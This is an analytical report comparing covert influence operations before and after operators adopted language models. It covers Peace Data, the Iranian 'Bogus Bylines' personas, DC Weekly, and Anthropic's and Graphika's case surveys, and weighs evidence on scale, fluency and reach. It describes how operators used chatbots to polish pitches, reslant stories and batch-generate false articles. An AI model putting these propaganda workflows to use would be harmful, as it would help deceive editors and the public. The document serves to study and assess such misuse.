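| Alice Donovan | At least partly stolen articles | Plagiarism | FBI surveillance, then press reports |
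| Peace Data | Freelancers and copied articles | A misspelt headline | FBI tip to Facebook |
| Invented experts | Unknown | One persona was both "he" and "she" in different biographies | An academic's suspicions, then stolen photos, false credentials and shared web hosting |
| Bogus Bylines | Drafts that ChatGPT refined | None reported | ChatGPT account records; Meta had caught one persona earlier |

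Peace Data's operators made mistakes when they wrote for themselves. For example, they misspelled "reduce" as "reduse" in a new headline for a copied article. Lacusta's Facebook posts usually quoted the articles directly, which Nimmo and colleagues suggested may have been a way to avoid errors. But Facebook began its investigation because of information from the FBI, not because of spelling mistakes.

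The 2020 network was exposed when people checked its authors. Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, first noticed suspicious posts by some of the personas. The Daily Beast then found that "Raphael Badani", a columnist for the conservative site Newsmax, used a photo of a San Diego businessman. The National University of Singapore could find no record of another persona's doctorate, a problem ChatGPT could not have fixed, though it could have improved the personas' biographies. The Arab Eye and Persia Now presented themselves as separate publications but shared an internet address and a Google Analytics account.

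Only one editor seems to have acted before the exposure. In September 2019, International Policy Digest removed an article by one of the network's personas after criticism of its sourcing, but by November another of the personas was writing for the site. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that "Michael Harrison", one of the seven names used in the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines, had already attracted attention in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles under that operation's bylines also kept appearing, until October.

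Editors often had no reason to look closely. Mina describes how the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, got a column by Ervin B. Hoskins from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was, because he trusted PeaceVoice. Yahoo News had carried a fake expert's article in much the same way in 2020, through a content-sharing arrangement with The National Interest, so in both cases deceiving one organisation led to two placements.

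Some editors also liked the arguments. The conservative magazine Human Events kept a fake expert's article online after the operation was exposed, explaining that "we still agree with the thesis of the piece". Such editors might have cared more about the argument than the quality of the prose, and might have been willing to tidy up clumsy writing in an article they wanted to publish.

ChatGPT changed the kind of evidence the operators left behind. Plagiarism can give an operator away even before publication. CounterPunch noted that it would have been suspicious if two authors had pitched the same article on the same day. Freelancers can talk to investigators. Newly generated text avoids both problems, but it leaves prompts with the chatbot's owner. Bogus Bylines lasted about 15 months, somewhat longer than the network of experts but not as long as Donovan. Four cases are far too few to say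 whether fluent AI text helps an operation survive, especially since the FBI knew about Donovan long before the public did.

### The failures that left no trace

All the older cases became known because somebody caught them. Like OpenAI's cases, they leave out teams whose pitches all failed. Bad English could have stopped many of those teams even if it never led to an exposure. There may also have been teams whose English was so good and personas so careful that nobody has caught them yet.

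The older cases are much stronger evidence that some teams did not need language models than that the models would not have helped others. Each team whose methods are known got good English by stealing it or by hiring people who could write it. ChatGPT would have been most useful to teams that could do neither, and those teams are largely missing from the record.

None of the three main comparisons was an Iranian operation, either, so they cannot directly test Linvill's view that an Iranian team would have struggled to get such articles published a few years ago. A better test would compare pitches from the same Iranian team before and after it began using ChatGPT, including the ones that editors rejected. Editors may still have some of those emails.

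## Studies and reports by others on what AI adds to propaganda

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares what DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website, published before and after its operators adopted a language model in September 2023. It is the best independent evidence on scale, one of the four benefits that OpenAI says AI gave the October operations. Nobody has made the same comparison for the Iranian team's work before and after it began using ChatGPT. Darren Linvill co-wrote the study, so his comments to NPR are not independent of its findings.

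### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet. Its operators bought a website template, invented the journalists, filled the pages with other outlets' stories and planted false ones among them, largely about corruption in Ukraine. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. The researchers had already downloaded an almost complete copy of the site, so the operators could not clean it up first.

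Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and from the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date the wording was new, though the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere on the same day. Some articles contained text that the operators had forgotten to delete, including a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article. Other leftover text described the political slant the operators had asked for, or rated a story's importance. The operators apparently used the model to help choose stories as well as to rewrite them.

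The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The operators had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline to avoid overstating the increase.

AI most likely raised DC Weekly's output by giving it more stories to use. Copying a story takes almost no work, and *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) notes that sceptics had doubted the value of language models to propagandists partly because disinformation was already extremely cheap to produce. But an operator who only copies needs sources that already have the right slant. With a model, the same operator could take a mainstream Fox News report and make it more cynical about Washington, or translate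 a story from Russian state media. Automatic scoring may also have made it quicker to choose among stories.

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed when the site switched to AI. The site's team slowed down for two months before returning with a new system, and it may also have hired people or received a bigger budget. War broke out between Israel and Hamas 17 days after the switch, which gave news sites more to publish. The study covers only one site and one switch, so it can't separate these causes from AI.

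The researchers also found that the site's topics changed. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it was spread among them:

*H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)*

Here *p₁* is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and one split equally between two topics has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it.

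The researchers interpret this as a broader range of content, but an average over articles measures how mixed the individual articles are. If half of a site's articles were purely about guns and the other half purely about football, its average would be zero, however different the two halves were. The operators' wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole became more varied.

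A second test compared June with October 2023. The researchers used another language model to score how confidently one could say that each article mentioned a given subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the new sources may have carried more of them.

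The researchers also tested persuasion on 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the site's credibility. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older articles increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

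The operators therefore published much more with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. The older articles were also fairly hard to match, because professional partisan writers wrote them. But AI did not make the site's propaganda more convincing, and a small decline could have gone undetected in a test of this size.

The study measures output and has no figures for how many people read the site. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such planted stories as carefully crafted and the rest of the site as a backdrop that made it look like a real news outlet. Most of the documented use of AI was for the backdrop. This may have helped the yacht story by making its source look respectable, but it is hard to see why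 publishing 2.4 times as much background material would have helped much more.

The finding about scale also applies poorly to Bogus Bylines. The Iranians placed about six articles a month, a number DC Weekly published in under two hours on an average day. Unlike a website owner, an operator who pitches to editors can't publish everything a model produces, only what the editors accept.

The study provides less evidence on efficiency, because nobody knows how many people ran the site or what they cost. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, published in March 2025, says that the Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its work on the 2016 American election. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week, probably with a far smaller team. But it already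 published in bulk before it used AI, and the agency's staff also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups. The comparison suggests that large labour savings are possible but doesn't show how much of them comes from AI.

### How readers responded to AI-written propaganda

The main experiment on fluency and polish predates ChatGPT. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six short articles from real covert campaigns run from Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style.

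Each respondent read articles on two of the topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything. One article claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. The table shows how many people agreed with the articles' main claims, averaged over the six topics.

| What people read | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
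| All the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic, with better prompts | 52.7% |

With almost no human help, GPT-3 wrote articles that had most of the effect of real propaganda. They fell slightly short mainly because a few were poor. After a person discarded the two that missed the point, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

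The 52.7 per cent figure probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. The researchers used the survey results themselves to identify the best article on each topic. Some of those articles will have come first partly by luck, and an operator choosing among three drafts before publication would not know which one readers would find most persuasive. The 45.6 and 46.4 per cent figures do not have this problem.

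Goldstein and colleagues also asked readers whether the articles were well written and whether the author's first language seemed to be English. GPT-3's articles rated at least as well as the original propaganda on both questions. This is the most relevant result for Bogus Bylines, because Iranian and Russian operations had published the original articles, some with typos and grammatical errors. Only 52.4 per cent of readers thought the originals were well written. A language model could match or improve on that English in 2021, so it is very plausible that much better models helped an Iranian team in 2025 and 2026.

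But the experiment did not test what the Iranian team did. GPT-3 wrote new articles of up to about 300 words, whereas the Iranians had ChatGPT refine long drafts and write to editors. An editor reads a submission more critically than a survey respondent and can reject it. No one has run the equivalent experiment of sending editors the same article in polished and clumsy English and counting the acceptances.

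Goldstein and colleagues tested GPT-3, and DC Weekly's text apparently came from a GPT-3 model too, so both tests of persuasion concern technology that is now several generations old. They may well understate what a current model can do for an operator. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to be at least as persuasive, and the March 2025 paper on election disinformation concluded that language models can consistently produce high-quality content for such operations.

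Newer work also looks at the effect of repetition, which a test of one article cannot measure. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, published in July 2025, examines campaigns that use AI to reword a message they would once have posted in identical copies. Rewording makes the posts look more like the views of separate people. This could make a batch of comments like the Iranian team's more useful, but only if the same people saw several of them.

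In all these experiments, participants are paid to read the material, while operators have to find readers. In a hypothetical example, if 400 people read an average GPT-3 article and it affected them as the articles in the 2021 survey did, replacing it with the original propaganda would add about 16 people who agreed with its claim. Getting the GPT-3 article to 4,000 readers instead would add nearly 700. Even a large improvement in the writing may matter less than a modest improvement in distribution, unless better writing also widens distribution.

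### Graphika's survey of AI-assisted campaigns

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from Ben Nimmo's former employer, Graphika, reviewed a range of campaigns that Graphika's analysts and others had exposed. It found that AI had helped operators produce more content faster, but the quality stayed low and few real people engaged with it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy thought AI had lowered standards by letting operators publish large amounts of careless work cheaply.

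Their examples include broken text, stiff synthetic newsreaders and prompts left in headlines. A network they call Falsos Amigos used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to pass off reports by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent news. The operators used AI to translate and summarise the reports and to design logos, but some of the pictures still carried CGTN's own logo. A person checking the page could have spotted and fixed that mistake, which had nothing to do with language.

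In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would make influence operations larger, cheaper, more credible and more persuasive. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy consider the predictions of more convincing operations largely overstated.

This conflicts with OpenAI's view that AI gave the October operations fluency and polish, but the conflict may largely come from which campaigns OpenAI and Graphika studied. Bogus Bylines had been publishing since July 2025, four months before Graphika's report, but the report does not include it. Researchers notice AI content most easily when it is bad, and a competent essay under an American-sounding name does not look like what Graphika calls "AI slop". Graphika also covered many videos and images, in which faults were easier to see than in edited prose.

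The finding of limited reach is also less certain than it seems, because Graphika relied on publicly visible engagement, such as likes and comments. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views. That would average about 27,000 views for each of the roughly 4,500 videos that Australian researchers had counted in 2023. Graphika found almost no genuine comments and judged that the videos had not attracted organic engagement. Many of the views may have come from automated accounts, but people also watch videos without commenting, and the public figures don't show how many views came from real people.

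The reach of CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, is harder to judge. The network appears to be closely related to DC Weekly, because Wack and colleagues cite research on CopyCop when they describe the sites that followed DC Weekly's exposure. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, while the French agency VIGINUM judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. These findings could both be true, because a false story can become famous when a politician repeats it without linking to the website that invented it, even if the website's own posts get hardly any likes.

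CyberScoop reported an older finding by Microsoft that AI-generated images in Chinese propaganda had drawn more engagement from real users than earlier material had. The finding does not show that the images reached a large audience. Images may improve distribution in a way that more text would not, because a striking image can make somebody stop scrolling. This difference matters when comparing the finding with the October cases, where ChatGPT's known work was almost entirely text.

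### What other technology companies have found

Graphika's report also quotes two assessments of AI's role in the many elections of 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, concluded that any impact of AI-generated deception on its platforms had been "modest and limited in scope". Anthropic said that election-related activity was less than 0.5 per cent of Claude's use, rising to just over 1 per cent shortly before the US election.

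Meta's statement is more informative about reach than Anthropic's percentage, since Meta can see how content spreads on its own platforms. Anthropic's percentage includes innocent questions about elections, and the share of a chatbot's traffic devoted to propaganda does not measure the propaganda's effect. Seven invented journalists writing six articles a month would generate too little traffic to be noticeable in such a figure.

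Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published four weeks before OpenAI's October report, is a newer and much more detailed account. It describes nine influence cases and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | What Claude did | How the content spread | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts, contracts and staff assessments | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
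| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news articles | About 70 fake news sites and linked X accounts | 2 |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysia | Built targeting and account-management tools; rewrote news | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Russian state-media staff | Wrote articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | — |
| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Wrote doctrine, plans and multilingual content | Iranian messaging platforms and other channels | 3 |
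| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | Generated false stories in batches | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | 3 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist; wrote content | The group's own media and other accounts | 2 |
| Kenyan political campaign | Generated posts in batches of 50 | X | 1 |
| Operation directed by the United Arab Emirates | Wrote speeches, reports and dossiers | About 300 fake accounts and a false human rights group | 3 |

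Anthropic found that most of this content drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions relied on state media, including radio and global television. The clearest example is the operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic linked to Politology, the network that Dark Clark's operators often asked about. Its main outlet was Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner group created and funded in 2017. AI helped write the station's broadcasts, but Wagner had provided the audience years before Claude existed.

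The man running that operation also used Claude for personnel work. He had it draft contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, devise criteria for scoring employees' articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. The Dark Clark operators similarly used ChatGPT to write reports on wages and staffing. The similarity makes their heavy use of AI for office work seem less unusual, though it does not establish that the same organisation ran both operations.

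The French agency's case is strong evidence that publishing more articles doesn't necessarily mean reaching more people. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly 90 times as many as the Iranian journalists placed, but was rated two categories lower than their articles. Part of the difference in ratings is due to how the scale defines a 4, and Anthropic shut the account down before the network had built an audience. Still, Anthropic found little observable engagement from real audiences with most of the articles it identified.

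Early bans also make the other ratings harder to interpret. If an AI company catches an operation while its staff are still setting up accounts, a low rating partly reflects how quickly the company acted. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample of propagandists who use Claude.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic cannot directly follow content once it leaves the chatbot. In the Emirati case, the operators wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the United Nations Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its overview of trends that such testimony was delivered at a live session, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. A speech to a few dozen diplomats could matter more than thousands of ignored posts, but Anthropic, which saw the drafts, is poorly placed to find out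 whether it did.

Anthropic calls AI's contribution "uplift", though it introduces the term for cyberattacks and measures harm rather than reach. For propaganda, it describes the benefit in terms of staff, saying that some of the planning documents Claude produced would otherwise have needed "a staffed program office". The comparison would be more useful if Anthropic estimated how many people that means and whether the work made any difference to the campaign.

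### Agreement and conflict with OpenAI's assessment

OpenAI and Anthropic agree most strongly about distribution. Both found that operations did best when established outlets carried their material, even though Anthropic studied a different chatbot and mostly different operators. The findings are not fully independent, since the companies use the same scale and exchange information (a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan case). They also involve different kinds of outlet, because the Iranians had to persuade editors, whereas Russian state-media staff were writing for their own employers. ChatGPT's prose could help persuade editors, but it had no comparable role for the state-media staff.

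Outside experts broadly share OpenAI's view that AI has improved existing methods more than replaced them. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations about the Burke Institute, described AI as "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations. She stressed that it removed the language mistakes that used to expose campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published three days before the October report, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

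Some analysts are more alarmed. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, warned that Iran's rapid production of AI-generated propaganda exposed companies and governments to highly targeted operations that could erode public trust. The warning is reasonable, especially during a war, but rapid production is a poor measure of danger on its own. The Iranian cases that OpenAI and Anthropic describe include a great deal of text that few people seem to have noticed.

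OpenAI's remark that AI made "some of the workflows easier" may be too modest as a general description. DC Weekly's operators had a model select stories, translate them and change their political slant, which let them use sources they could not simply have copied. The operator in Bangladesh ran a largely automated system that produced false stories in batches and scheduled videos weeks ahead. AI changed how these operators organised their work. OpenAI's description fits Dark Clark much better, because people still did most of the work there.

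AI can clearly multiply what an operation publishes, as DC Weekly and the French agency did with thousands of articles, but neither October operation depended on this for its best results. Of the four benefits OpenAI named, fluency has the best independent support for Bogus Bylines, since readers in an experiment rated even GPT-3's English at least as highly as that of real foreign propaganda. The same experiment supports the claim that AI adds polish, but Graphika's examples challenge it, and many of those came from operators who evidently did not check their work.

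DC Weekly's operators were using what appears to have been an OpenAI model, and members of Congress had repeated its yacht story by the end of 2023. Under Nimmo's criteria, that would probably qualify for a 5, almost three years before OpenAI gave Dark Clark that record rating. Dark Clark was therefore probably not the first operation with access to an OpenAI model to get a politician to respond to an invented story. In both cases, the story that politicians picked up owed more to the people who devised it than to any AI work that outsiders have documented.
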